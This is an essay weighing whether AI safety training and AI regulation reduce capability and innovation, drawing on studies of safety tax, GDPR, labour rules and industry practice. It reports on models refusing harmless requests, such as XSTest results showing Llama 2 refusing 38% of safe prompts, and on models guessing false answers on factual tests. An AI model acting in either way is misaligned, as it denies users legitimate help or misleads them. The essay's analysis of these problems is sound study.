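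*SAVeR²*, from November 2026, uses reinforcement learning, the case that Huang and colleagues left open. The model first learns from examples of reasoning about safety. The researchers then select training questions of moderate difficulty and reward the model for responses that pass automatic checks. The model would learn little from questions it always or never gets right, because all its attempts would earn the same reward.

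This research is biased because a team that proposes a remedy has a reason to show a large tax under older methods and a small one under its own. The experiments also mostly involve open models far smaller than the ones leading companies sell. They are good evidence that developers can reduce the tax, but much weaker evidence of how large it is for OpenAI's or Anthropic's current models.

### Refusing harmless requests

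The tests behind these figures contain few questions that sound dangerous, so they miss the problem users are most likely to notice, which is that the model refuses legitimate questions. A model can score as well as before in mathematics and still refuse to tell a nurse the maximum safe dose of a painkiller.

Researchers measure needless refusal by writing harmless questions that resemble harmful ones and counting how many a model refuses. *XSTest* (Röttger and colleagues, 2024) contains 250 safe questions, such as how to "kill" a Python process (a running computer program). It also contains 200 unsafe ones, because otherwise a model that answered everything would get a perfect score. Meta's Llama 2 refused 38% of the safe questions outright when it ran with its standard written instructions. It refused fewer than half as many without them, so much of the needless refusal came from those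 instructions, a paragraph of text that anyone could edit.

People also disagree about which refusals are needless. Huang and colleagues asked their models for the Spanish equivalent of the English "f-word", which a Spanish dictionary would list. The untreated model found a correct answer, which the judging model marked as harmful, and the DirectRefusal model declined. If the 1,000 test questions include many like this, some of the fall in harmful answers is a loss to users, and DirectRefusal reduces the model's usefulness by more than the reasoning scores suggest.

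Better training can make a model more likely to refuse harmful questions and less likely to refuse harmless ones. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* describes a method that does this with deliberately difficult examples. Both can improve because telling harmful questions from harmless ones, such as a poisoner's from a worried parent's, is a skill. At any given level of that skill, however, a more cautious model refuses more harmless questions.

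### Safety scores that rise with capability

A company can also report progress on safety that it would have made anyway. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues combined dozens of models' results on general tests into a measure of capability, then checked how closely scores on each safety test correlated with it. Many safety scores rose with both capability and the amount of computing used in training.

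A model that has learned more facts will usually do better on a test of whether it repeats common misconceptions, even if nobody has tried to make it more honest. Ren and colleagues call it safetywashing when a company advertises such a gain as the result of its safety work. They propose that safety research should concentrate on goals that researchers can show, by measurement, to be distinct from general progress.

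Safety and capability are not in conflict where safety scores rise with capability. But to judge whether a company is investing in safety, people need tests on which a more capable model does not automatically do better. One example is a test for knowledge that could help someone build a weapon, because the more capable models in Ren and colleagues' data had more of this knowledge.

Later results on reasoning models also suggest that safety does not automatically improve with capability. *ThinkSafe* cites a study that found a negative correlation between reasoning ability and safety. Among Huang and colleagues' three models, the better a model reasoned before safety training, the more harmful answers it gave. Three models are too few to establish a pattern. Still, the results are compatible with *Safetywashing*, since a model may learn more about what is true or ethical without becoming more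 likely to refuse harmful requests.

### Whether more capable models guess less

Reliability is a further test, because a model that makes up an answer can do harm without anyone misusing it. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis asks models factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* also gives a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

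Knowing a lot and declining to guess are evidently different abilities. In autumn 2026, guessing rates for leading models ranged from 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, yet Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second in overall capability. It scored five points higher than GPT-6 Astra on the overall index, while its guessing rate was nine points higher than the 50% reported in Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by current standards, guessed only 8% of the time.

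But the guessing rate alone exaggerates the danger of the most knowledgeable models, because they have fewer occasions to guess. Readers can estimate from the published figures how many wrong answers each model gives per 100 questions.

| Model | Correct answers | Guessing rate | Wrong answers per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | 2 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | 4 or 5 |
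| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | about 57% | 12 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | 50% | 17 |

Fable is more likely than Opus to guess when it does not know an answer, but it gives fewer wrong answers because it knows more. Capability therefore reduces errors, but it has not removed the need for models to hold back from guessing. Argon knows far less than Fable and still gives only a sixth as many wrong answers.

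Google's Carbon model attempted about 13 more questions per 100 than its more cautious Argon model and got about ten of them right. Most people looking up a historical date would accept about three more wrong answers for ten more right ones, but a pharmacist might not. Part of the improvement came from Carbon's greater knowledge, so the figures do not show how many correct answers Argon withheld through caution.

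A developer can also improve reliability and capability at once. GPT-6 Astra's guessing rate on an earlier version of the test was 51%, down from 92% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, while its accuracy rose by four points. Artificial Analysis (2026) noted that some other models had lost accuracy when they began to guess less. The models also differ in size and training data, so these comparisons cannot isolate an alignment tax, but they do show that a more reliable model need not be less capable.

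Models guess partly because many tests reward it. If a wrong answer and a blank both score zero, a guess can only help, and a developer who trains for high scores will get a model that guesses. Artificial Analysis subtracts wrong answers in the net score for its test. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported that when the firm launched the test, all but three models were more likely to give a false answer than a correct one. A year later, the models in the table were all well above that level, after the firm had removed questions that had become too easy.

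The firm's main index still gives little weight to avoiding false answers, which counts for 5% of the total, compared with 10% for answering correctly (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Companies competing for first place on such a ranking have a stronger incentive to train a model to recall more facts than to train it to decline questions it cannot answer correctly.

### Unreliability and adoption

If unreliable products put customers off, making them more reliable should help innovation spread. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that organisations adopt AI slowly where errors are dangerous. They give the example of Epic, an American company whose medical records software serves 54% of US patients. Epic sold hospitals a model that was supposed to give early warning of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

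Epic claimed that its sepsis model was 76% to 83% accurate, but the first full independent study found 63%, according to Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Transparency an Epic Deception*. These percentages measure how often the model gives a patient with sepsis a higher risk score than a patient without it, so 50% would be chance. The model caught only 7% of the sepsis cases that doctors had missed, where a warning would have helped most.

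Narayanan and Kapoor trace the failure to the model's inputs, which included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later study in which the tool did no better than a coin toss on data from before patients had received tests or treatment. Much of its apparent accuracy came from data that reflected doctors' existing suspicion of sepsis.

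Many hospitals adopted Epic's tool, which weakens the case as evidence that unreliability prevents adoption. Epic paid some of them up to $1 million each to use it, and treated the model as a trade secret, which kept outside researchers from testing it. Poor reliability limited the benefit to patients much more clearly than it limited sales. Independent testing before the launch might have delayed the product, but patients would have lost little by waiting for a tool that barely worked.

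### How much different safety measures cost

Many safety measures do not change the model. Testing before release, monitoring a model's actions and running it in a sandbox have an alignment tax of zero, although they use staff and computing power and may delay a launch. Filters that screen questions and answers also leave the model's abilities intact, but they can block legitimate users. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tested a filter against requests for help with weapons. It increased refusals in real use by 0.38 percentage points, which would mean 38,000 more refusals a day on a service that handles ten million daily requests. It also increased computing costs by 23.7%.

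Training a model to refuse can have almost no effect on its capabilities or reduce them greatly. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, the loss on GPQA ranged from one point to 23, and the crudest training examples produced the largest losses. Older results from large models, including GPT-4's unchanged exam scores, suggest that a company with more data and time can usually keep the loss near the lower end of that range. A large, unavoidable loss of general ability is therefore unlikely, but nobody outside the companies can quantify the loss without before-and-after scores for the leading models of 2026.

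The claim that safety reduces capability is strongest when a developer deliberately removes an ability. A model that cannot explain how to make a virus more transmissible is also less useful to a scientist developing a vaccine against it, and better training cannot entirely prevent this loss when both tasks need the same knowledge. A company can offer the full model to researchers whose identity it has checked, so that most of the loss falls on people it has not approved.

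## Whether regulation reduces innovation

A law can slow a company down even if safety training doesn't make its models less capable. Staff have to learn what the law requires and document their compliance, investors may wait to see how officials enforce it, and a fine can wipe out a small firm's profits. Relatively few economists have tested whether such burdens reduce innovation. Much of the research concerns environmental law, though studies of employment and privacy laws are also useful.

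### A size threshold in France

When a French company reaches 50 employees, it must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of its payroll, form a health and safety committee and appoint a union representative, among other duties. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, by Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, uses this threshold to compare firms just below it with others. The paper matches patents to the tax records of 182,347 firms from 1994 to 2007, most of which had fewer than 100 employees.

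Larger firms are generally more likely to file patents, but the share that did so dropped among firms with just under 50 employees. Firms that stay at 49 might differ from others in ways unrelated to the law, so Aghion and colleagues also looked at how 20,640 manufacturing exporters reacted when foreign demand for their products rose. On average, a 10% increase in market size led to about 1.1% more patents. The response was much weaker among firms with 45 to 49 employees, probably because a successful product would have forced them to hire, and reaching 50 employees was expensive.

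To estimate the loss to the whole economy, Aghion and colleagues used a model in which the rules act like a tax on profits. They put the tax at 2.6% and the loss of innovation at 5.7%, enough to reduce French growth from about 1.7% to 1.6% a year. These estimates are much less certain than the drop below the threshold. They depend on patenting rising more slowly with size above 50 employees (a slope of 1.709) than below 45 (1.801). If the two slope estimates are independent, the difference of 0.092 has a standard error of about 0.11, so it could easily be due to chance. Other methods gave a tax of between 1% and 5%.

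The rules reduced incremental patents but not radical ones, which Aghion and colleagues identified by later citations or by the novelty of the text. A firm that will cross the threshold anyway has a reason to attempt something big enough to justify the cost. However, an earlier study of multinational companies found that employment protection reduced radical innovation but not incremental innovation, and another found that such laws increased innovation in American states. If labour laws differ this much in their effects, the French figure is a poor guide to what a law on AI safety would do.

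The study is more useful as a warning about exemptions. Lawmakers often exempt small companies to protect innovation, but an exemption that ends abruptly at a certain size gives companies a reason to stay small. The reporting duty in President Biden's order began at 10^26 computing operations, so a developer could have avoided it by training slightly smaller models. That might reduce risk if larger models are more dangerous, but France gets no comparable benefit when a firm stays at 49 employees.

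### Mobile apps and data protection

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is a closer comparison for AI law than the French labour rules, because its purpose is to stop digital products from harming people. Since it took effect on 25 May 2018, companies have had to protect personal data, let people see and erase it, and in many cases ask for consent before using it. Fines can reach 4% of annual revenue or 20 million euros, whichever is larger.

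*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared around the time the GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps per quarter fell by 47.2%.

The apps that disappeared accounted for only about 3% of use, so their loss probably mattered little. The missing new apps matter more, because the number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40%, which suggests that the decline included apps many people would have wanted. Janßen and colleagues estimate that consumers will eventually lose about a third of the benefit they get from apps if new ones keep arriving at this lower rate. The estimate leaves out the value of privacy, which improved somewhat. The share of new apps that asked for access to sensitive data, such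 as location or contacts, fell from about 50% to 44%, though part of this drop continued an earlier trend.

The main weakness of Janßen and colleagues' evidence is the lack of a comparison group. In the year after GDPR took effect, 42.1% of apps from EU developers disappeared, but so did between 37.7% and 50% of apps from developers in six distant countries, including India and Japan. The researchers conclude that the law affected developers everywhere, but the same figures would fit a cause unrelated to the law.

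A group at the University of Oxford (2022) proposed Google's removal of outdated apps as such a cause. In December 2017 Google announced that it would remove apps whose developers had not updated them for recent versions of Android, the first big clear-out in its store's ten-year history. The number of apps in Google's store began to fall in late March 2018, almost two months before GDPR took effect, and Apple's store had no similar drop.

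This objection seriously weakens the claim that GDPR drove out a third of apps, but not the claim about new apps. By late 2018 the number of new apps had also halved in Apple's store, where Google's clear-out had no direct effect. New apps might have declined in both stores for another reason, such as a market that was filling up. The number of new apps in Google's store kept falling, from about 100,000 a quarter after GDPR took effect to about 60,000 a quarter in 2020.

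Janßen and colleagues collected more direct evidence in 2019 by surveying 650 German developers. One in seven had removed an app because of GDPR's requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already built. GDPR therefore kept some apps off the market, but these answers do not show that it kept half of them off. The survey did not cover developers who had left the business or apps that nobody started to build.

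### Investment in young companies

*The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021) examines GDPR's effect on investment by comparing deals in European technology ventures with deals in the United States and the rest of the world from January 2014 to April 2019. Monthly deals in EU ventures fell by 26.1% relative to American ones, according to *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021), a summary by the journal's publisher, INFORMS.

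The fall in European deals is measured relative to American deals, so it also reflects any change in American deals. If American deals had risen from 100 to 110 a month while European deals fell from 100 to 81, the relative fall would be about 26%, although European deals had fallen by only 19%. The method assumes that without GDPR, European deals would have followed the American trend.

The details make GDPR a more plausible cause than a general European slump. Ventures that relied heavily on data saw a relative fall of about 31%, and ventures up to three years old saw one of 30.3%. The effects were also much larger after enforcement began in 2018 than after the EU adopted the law in 2016.

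But the data cover less than a year of enforcement, and the fall in deals was larger in the first six months than afterwards. Some investors may have been waiting to see how strict regulators would be. Others may have moved their money from Europe to the United States, which would lower the European figure and raise the American one, so the difference between them would overstate Europe's loss. Deals are also an imperfect measure of innovation, since some of the lost ones would have funded companies that failed.

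*How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025) found that after GDPR, American investors were less likely to lead a group of investors in a European company or to fund one alone. This suggests that Europe lost some expertise as well as money, because a lead investor examines the company and organises the others.

The costs of GDPR probably fell hardest on small companies. America's 500 largest companies spent about $7.8 billion on compliance by May 2018, or $16 million each, according to figures cited in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (Bradford, 2024). Google can easily afford $16 million, but even a much smaller bill could use up money a start-up needs for its product. This gives some support to J. D. Vance's argument in Paris that restrictions favour established companies.

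### Other explanations for Europe's lag

European companies account for less than 4% of the market value of the world's 70 largest online platforms, and American companies for 73%. Many critics blame European rules. O'Sullivan and Thierer, for example, wrote in Communications of the ACM that America succeeded partly because it decided in the 1990s to leave the internet largely unregulated, while more cautious countries lost talent.

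Bradford argues that four other causes explain most of the gap. Different languages and national laws make it hard for a European company to expand across the continent, whereas Amazon could sell English-language books to the whole United States from the start. European companies struggle to raise large sums once they have outgrown their first investors. Harsh bankruptcy laws deter founders from taking risks, and immigration policy attracts too few skilled foreigners. In a shorter version for the website ProMarket, Bradford adds inflexible labour markets as a cause and notes that 55% of America's billion-dollar start-ups have an immigrant founder.

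The dates also make GDPR an unlikely explanation for the absence of a European Google, since Google was already 19 years old when the law took effect. But Europe had an earlier data protection law, from 1995. The legal scholar Tal Zarsky, whom Bradford cites for the opposing view, wrote that if the whole world had strictly followed that law, there might have been no Facebook, Gmail or Amazon. Nobody can test his claim directly, but it shows that GDPR's late arrival does not rule out European regulation in general as a cause.

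A rough calculation supports Bradford on the size of the effect. If GDPR cut European venture deals by 26%, removing it would raise them by about 35%. American companies invest six times as much in AI as European ones, and a 35% increase would leave most of a gap that size. Privacy law alone is therefore too small a cause to explain the difference, although deals and total investment are different measures and the effects of many laws could add up.

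Bradford's article supports a narrower conclusion than its title suggests, that digital rules are not the main reason Europe has few technology giants. Digital rules could still reduce innovation even if other causes of Europe's lag are important, and Bradford accepts that GDPR burdened small companies. Several of the other causes she gives are also regulation, including bankruptcy law, employment law and differences between national rules. The French threshold study is evidence that one of these, employment law, reduces innovation.

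How countries divide up their rules may matter as much as how strict the rules are. CERRE's *EU Regulation and Institutions for Digital Competitiveness* (2025), from a Brussels research centre on regulation, blames a combination of fragmented and sometimes low-quality rules, an incomplete single market and inefficient institutions. EPICENTER's *Europe's TechReg Paradox* (2025), from a network of free-market think tanks, counts nearly 100 technology laws and more than 270 digital regulators in the EU. It uses these numbers to argue for less regulation, but they support having fewer regulators at least as well. Having to explain the same product to several authorities raises a start-up's costs without making anyone safer.

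Bradford also argues that rules can encourage innovation, an idea called the Porter hypothesis after the economist Michael Porter. When a rule makes a product unacceptable, companies redesign it, and the first to find a good solution wins customers. If the gains exceed the cost of compliance, the rule has increased innovation. Bradford's example is Apple, which in 2021 began asking iPhone users whether to let apps track them. Apple's advertising revenue rose sharply, while Meta said the change would cost it billions of dollars a year. This shows that privacy can be profitable, but Apple made the change largely as a business strategy, and part of its gain came at Meta's expense.

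### Aviation and medicines

Supporters of AI regulation often point to industries that grew under strict safety rules. Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025) write in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* that no field with major public implications has flourished without a regulatory framework. By their figures, the risk of a fatal crash per flight was 1 in 25,000 for American and Canadian passengers in 1959, and in recent years has been about 1 in 29 million in the United States or the EU. They credit rules such as the 1958 law that created the US Federal Aviation Administration and guidelines from the 1980s for assessing the safety of aircraft systems.

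These figures show that flying became more than 1,000 times safer, but not that rules caused the industry to grow. They do not isolate the effect of rules on safety either, because jet engines, radar and pilot training also improved, and airlines had their own reasons to avoid crashes. The series starts a year after Congress created the new regulator, so it does not compare a regulated industry with an unregulated one.

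Safety rules could still have helped the industry grow, since people are less likely to fly if they fear a crash. Passengers cannot inspect an engine themselves, so a regulator's inspections make it easier to trust a new airline or aircraft. But governments have also imposed aviation rules that did little for safety, such as US federal control of fares and routes. Congress ended that control in 1978 but kept the safety rules, and air travel continued to grow and become safer. The history of aviation is therefore consistent with the view that some regulation helps an industry and some holds it back.

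Eguiluz and colleagues cite the 1962 American law that required rigorous trials of new drugs after the thalidomide disaster. Such trials probably help innovation by letting doctors tell effective drugs from useless ones, so a company that develops a good drug can prove its value. But trials also take time and money, as O'Sullivan and Thierer illustrate with the ulcer drug misoprostol. A law can therefore improve the average drug while reducing the number of drugs. Neither example shows the overall effect on innovation, because each was chosen to illustrate a single kind of mistake, either selling a harmful drug or delaying a useful one.

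The comparison with aviation is also hard to reconcile with the paper's argument for early regulation. Eguiluz and colleagues rely on the Collingridge dilemma, which holds that people cannot foresee a technology's harms when it is new, and that by the time the harms are clear, the technology is too well established to change easily. Yet aviation regulators learned much of what they know by investigating crashes, and kept revising their rules for decades after jets entered service. Learning from failures in this way works for AI products whose failures are visible and limited, such as a faulty hiring tool, but not where the first failure could be catastrophic.

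Part of the paper's conclusion also follows from its definition of innovation. Eguiluz and colleagues treat innovation as "inherently synonymous with responsible innovation", so a profitable product that violates people's rights does not count, and a law that blocks it cannot reduce innovation by doing so. The definition reflects a reasonable view of what society should want, but critics who predict fewer new products or less investment could still be right.

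### The cost of AI rules

There is little causal evidence on whether AI laws themselves reduce innovation. The AI Act's high-risk rules will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so nobody can yet compare companies before and after they take effect. Bradford wrote in 2024 that research on technology rules other than privacy law "remains undeveloped".

The best-known figures for the AI Act are forecasts from 2021, based on the first draft. The European Commission estimated that meeting the requirements would cost about 6,000 to 7,000 euros for a high-risk system worth 170,000 euros, or roughly 4%, with further costs for checking compliance. The Center for Data Innovation forecast that the Act would cost the European economy 31 billion euros over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20%. The added cost depends largely on how many of the required tests and records a careful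 company would produce anyway. The requirements add little work for a bank that already documents its credit models, but more for a start-up that has to set up a documentation system.

GDPR already imposes some costs on European AI companies. Bradford describes a survey by James Bessen and colleagues which found that the law could hurt small AI start-ups. These companies have few customers of their own, so they often need data from other companies to train their models, and GDPR makes that data more expensive to obtain.

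The investment study suggests that researchers could measure the AI Act's effect without waiting for 2027, because deals in consumer-facing ventures had already fallen before GDPR became enforceable. Investors evidently react to rules in advance. Researchers could compare investment in European start-ups that make high-risk products, such as hiring software, with investment in those that make low-risk ones, and then check whether the gap differs from the one in the United States. Weak capital markets should affect both groups of European start-ups, so a fall in investment in only the high-risk group would point to the Act. The repeated changes to the Act's timetable would make the result harder to interpret, because investors may be reacting to uncertainty about the rules rather than to the rules themselves.

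CERRE's *Designing Innovation-Friendly Regulation* (2026) concludes from the wider evidence that regulation does least harm to innovation when it sets ambitious goals and lets companies choose how to meet them. Very strict rules can deter investment or drive companies out of a market, while under very weak ones companies may pay to comply without changing what they do. For example, a law could require that hiring software not reject qualified women more often than qualified men, and leave the method to the developer. This would encourage developers to look for better methods, whereas prescribing one test would encourage them to focus on passing it.

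### Whether cheap duties remove the trade-off

In *Beyond the False Dichotomy*, the legal scholar Maarten Herbosch (2026) argues that effective AI regulation need not sacrifice innovation. Herbosch compares how two extremes, the AI Act and a proposed ten-year moratorium on enforcing American state laws that regulate AI, affect non-discrimination law and liability law, which decides who pays for harm. The US House of Representatives passed the moratorium in 2025, but the Senate removed it.

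In both areas, an AI system may perform billions of calculations to reach a decision, and even its developer often cannot predict or explain the result. For example, a rejected job applicant who suspects that software discriminated against her may be unable to show how it reached its decision, and the employer may be unable to show that the decision was fair.

Herbosch concludes that neither extreme deals with this difficulty well, and that both undermine their own aims. The AI Act is meant to protect fundamental rights, but its sweeping duties can cover systems that need little control, miss harms that matter, and split people's legal protection among overlapping rules. The moratorium, intended to help innovation, would leave companies uncertain about their liability to people their products harm. A company that sells hiring software, for example, would still face lawsuits, without clear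 rules on what it should have recorded or tested.

Herbosch instead proposes adding a few procedural duties to existing law, such as thorough documentation and clear responsibility for each system. If the employer had to keep records of how the software was tested, the applicant's lawyer could examine them, and a careful employer could use them in its defence. Herbosch expects such measures to achieve the most safety "with minimal cost to innovation".

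Procedural duties have some cost, and it is not always small. GDPR includes many such duties. When Janßen and colleagues asked German app developers about the challenges of compliance, 85% mentioned administrative burdens and 48% additional costs. Some had to pay for data protection officers and legal advice. These costs do not shrink in proportion to the company, so a record-keeping duty that takes a month of one employee's time is trivial for Google but serious for a team of four. Lawmakers could reduce the burden by providing standard forms or asking for less detail where little can go wrong.

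Herbosch calls the proposed system "Pareto optimal", an economics term for a situation in which nobody can get more of one good thing without giving up some of another. A country with badly designed rules can gain both safety and innovation by improving them. Once it has made all such improvements, any further gain in safety reduces innovation. Herbosch's proposal reduces and postpones the trade-off but does not remove it.

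How much this matters depends on the harm. For biased hiring software, good records and the threat of a lawsuit may be enough, but they would do much less to prevent a catastrophe. A regulator trying to prevent one might have to delay a model's release until its developer showed it was safe, and some of the delayed models would turn out to have been harmless.

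## How product teams and laboratory staff respond to safety work

Within organisations, the claim is that safety work delays products. A law or a better training method makes AI safer only if people inside companies do the work it requires, and those people usually have a launch date to meet. Most of the evidence on how they cope comes from their own accounts.

### What 161 studies found

Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 peer-reviewed studies of how companies practise responsible AI. They began with 45 studies they already knew, searched databases in computer science and other fields, and followed citations until they found nothing new. They included studies that involved people who work in industry and appeared between 2018 and August 2025, and excluded papers that only proposed or tested a tool.

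Interviews were the main method in 106 of the studies, with an average of 27 participants. Another 28 studies used surveys and 26 used workshops, but only two ran controlled experiments. The literature therefore describes well what staff see as obstacles, but it is poor at measuring how large those obstacles are or what would remove them. It is also mostly Western, since only nine studies had participants in Asia. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research, and all nine have published studies of this kind, so they know the field well but are partly assessing their own work.

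Deng and colleagues found that practice had improved. Before about 2022, many developers had never tested a system for bias, and some who found a problem had come across it by chance. Since 2023, researchers have more often met teams with regular testing procedures, specialist staff and standard documentation. In some companies, good documentation now counts towards an employee's performance targets. The most convincing evidence comes from researchers who interviewed the same 26 people in 2020 and 2023 and found that they thought the industry had begun to take AI ethics more seriously. Most other comparisons involve different people at different companies, and people who agree to talk about responsible AI are probably more interested in it than their colleagues. Awareness has very likely risen, but the size of the increase is unknown.

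More than 120 of the papers describe staff who lack the expertise for safety work, including some whose job it is. In one study, participants tried to make a model fair to women by deleting the column that recorded each person's sex. That often fails because other information, such as a gap in someone's employment history, can still indicate their sex.

More than 120 papers report that companies give responsible AI a lower priority than other development. Staff often have to fit their checks into a schedule that a product team has already set, so they test only for the obvious problems. Senior managers frequently resist the work when it would cost money or delay a launch. Start-ups find this work hardest, because they have few spare people and may run out of money before the product is ready.

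These findings show that deadlines limit the time for safety work, but they don't establish that safety work delays products. When a team skips a bias test, there is no delay to measure. Managers who resist such tests may be right about how much delay they would cause, or may overestimate it because they have never let anyone finish one. Deng and colleagues report pushback and shortages of time, but do not report how many days a review adds to a project.

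Staff told researchers that managers are more likely to find time for safety work when staff make it easier, point to long-term profit and reputation, show that customers want it, or cite the law. Citing the law is especially useful in companies that already have a compliance department, and even a law that has not yet taken effect can be enough. Regulation can therefore bring the people who do this work money and authority as well as a burden. But many of them also fear that their checks will be reduced to filling in forms, which would satisfy a regulator without changing the product.

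### Product managers and the pressure to ship

Product managers decide what a software team works on and how much time each task gets. Engineers and ethics staff tend to see them as gatekeepers who could stop a harmful product. Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 product managers in the United States to learn how they see themselves, and surveyed 303 people in related jobs, about half of them American. Google funded the study, which was published as *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*.

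The most common difficulty in the survey, reported by 77% of respondents, was a lack of clarity about what "responsibility" looks like. Only 17% said they were unclear about expectations or about the relevance to their own role, which is a separate problem. The 77% figure needs some caution because 27% of respondents ticked "None" on the same list of difficulties. The two shares add up to more than 100%, so at least 12 people must have given both answers.

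A lack of resources or tools was a problem for 46% of respondents, and a lack of incentives for 37%. The interviews explain the incentives better than the survey does. A product manager whom the paper calls Jae said that "promotions and rewards are very tied to shipping stuff", so anyone whose product is held up may miss a promotion. Jae also found it "really scary" that everyone was releasing AI features that nobody tracked or audited. In Jae's view, the disaster came when a company stopped people from shipping without telling them how to proceed.

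That complaint suggests that vague standards cause some of the delay. If a reviewer can reject a hiring tool but can't say what result would be acceptable, the team can't plan the work. With a fixed target, the team can schedule the test like any other task. Teams may aim for the target and ignore harms it doesn't measure, but fixed targets would probably make safety work look less like an open-ended threat to the launch.

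About 80% of the respondents had taken at least one step to use generative AI responsibly.

| Practice | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Protecting private data | 47% |
| Taking a course in responsible AI | 43% |
| Asking about the limits of the data or model | 38% |
| Documenting data or models, or similar openness | 31% |
| Using methods that help explain a model's output | 30% |
| Testing for bias | 30% |
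| Auditing the AI tools | 25% |
| Adversarial testing | 14% |

Adversarial testing means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave. The 14% figure for such testing is a share of survey respondents, not of AI products. People could take part if they merely used generative AI in their daily work. Fewer than half described themselves as product managers, and almost a quarter worked in product marketing. Someone who uses a chatbot to draft advertisements has little reason to test it this way.

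Smith and colleagues then examined which conditions at work were associated with each practice, and they report the results as odds ratios. The odds of something are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 20% chance gives odds of 0.25. An odds ratio divides the odds in one group by the odds in another. If people whose leaders are committed to responsible AI have odds of 0.5 of testing for bias, and other people have odds of 0.25, the odds ratio is 2.

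For leadership commitment, the odds ratios ranged from 1.9 to 4.4 across the eight practices. For a company policy on generative AI, they ranged from 2.2 for audits to 14.4 for adversarial testing. The paper's abstract describes the last figure as "up to fourteen times more likely", which overstates the effect because it treats odds as probabilities. Suppose that 5% of people without a policy do adversarial testing. Multiplying their odds by 14.4 gives a probability of about 43%, which is roughly nine times as high. The gap between the two measures is wider for more common practices. If 40% of people without committed leaders follow a practice, an odds ratio of 4.4 means that about 75% of people with committed leaders do, which is less than double. The figure of 14.4 also depends on only about 43 people who had done any adversarial testing, so the true ratio could be much smaller or larger.

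These ratios don't show that a policy causes anyone to test. A company worried about its AI products might hire testers and write a policy in the same month, or a team that already tests might write the policy afterwards. Because the same person answered both sets of questions, someone who cares about the subject may also be more likely to know that a policy exists and to remember having followed it. Smith and colleagues adjusted for industry and company size but could not rule out these explanations, and they say that some conditions and practices may belong to a single strategy. A company could find out more by introducing a policy in a randomly chosen half of its teams and comparing them with the rest a year later.

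Clear incentives were associated with six of the eight practices. The exceptions were documentation and protecting private data, for which the odds ratios were about 1.6 and not statistically significant. Smith and colleagues conclude that individuals can carry out these less demanding practices without a reward, while audits and adversarial tests need the organisation's support. The distinction makes sense, because one person can read a supplier's terms of service in an afternoon but can't assemble a team of testers. The survey supports it less strongly than the interviews do, since an odds ratio of 1.6 in a sample of this size is compatible with a modest effect.

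Few of the product managers saw themselves as gatekeepers. They thought their role was to follow standards set by more senior people. One, called Peter in the paper, assumed that his colleagues had already approved a tool as responsible by the time it reached him. If engineers wait for the product manager to raise an ethical problem, and the product manager trusts that another department has dealt with it, nobody may start the safety work. It then causes no delay, but the product can reach customers without anyone having decided that it was safe enough.

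### Presenting ethics as product quality

The specialists whom companies hire to raise fairness and safety problems have often had to rely on persuasion. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people, 21 who worked mainly on ethics and four in other machine-learning jobs. Most found their colleagues friendly and heard very little opposition to fairness or safety in principle, but colleagues often objected that they lacked time. A former employee of a large technology company summed up the usual answer as "We don't have time for this, we have to get to launch."

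Some of them responded by changing their vocabulary. Kate, a doctoral student who had worked at several companies, very rarely said "fairness" or "ethics" to engineers because she considered the words loaded. She told product teams she was there to help them make a better product, a goal she found everyone could support. Ali and colleagues explain this approach as a way to connect ethics with what the company already sees as its main task.

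The approach suits many problems. Speech software that misunderstands people with a Scottish or Nigerian accent is unfair to them and works badly. Fixing it helps those users and wins customers, so the team doesn't have to choose between safety and innovation. The specialists could also sometimes correct false fears. Dave, who worked on trust and safety, often met engineers who expected his suggestions to make their models less accurate, but he did not find that this happened. His experience fits the evidence that the loss of capability from safer training depends heavily on the method.

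Product quality is a poor guide when a product harms people who neither use it nor pay for it. A system that helps landlords reject tenants may please every landlord. Product quality is also a poor guide when the harm comes from the feature that makes money. James, an intern at a company that earned its revenue from users' attention, had to look for proof that the company would lose more money by leaving its platform alone than by slowing it down. He never saw evidence that strong while he was there. The company didn't ask for equally strong evidence that its usual policy was harmless, so the lack of proof favoured growth.

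Several interviewees described cases in which the right answer was to leave AI out of a feature, which is hard to present as an improvement to the AI. If managers only ever hear safety work described as a way to improve quality, they may never consider how much time or revenue they are willing to give up when safety requires it. Deng and colleagues found a related worry in other studies, that arguments from profit lead companies to adopt fairness tools for publicity and drop them when they are no longer profitable.

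Even good arguments often failed to change products. Ali and colleagues cite a survey in which 80% of algorithm auditors said they had made recommendations that companies did not carry out. Frequent reorganisations broke up the personal relationships the specialists depended on, and James had three managers in three months. Dave left a job in which he expected to have to tell teams to cancel products just before launch, without the seniority to make the decision or any protection if they blamed him. Many interviewees thought colleagues from marginalised groups ran greater risks when they spoke up.

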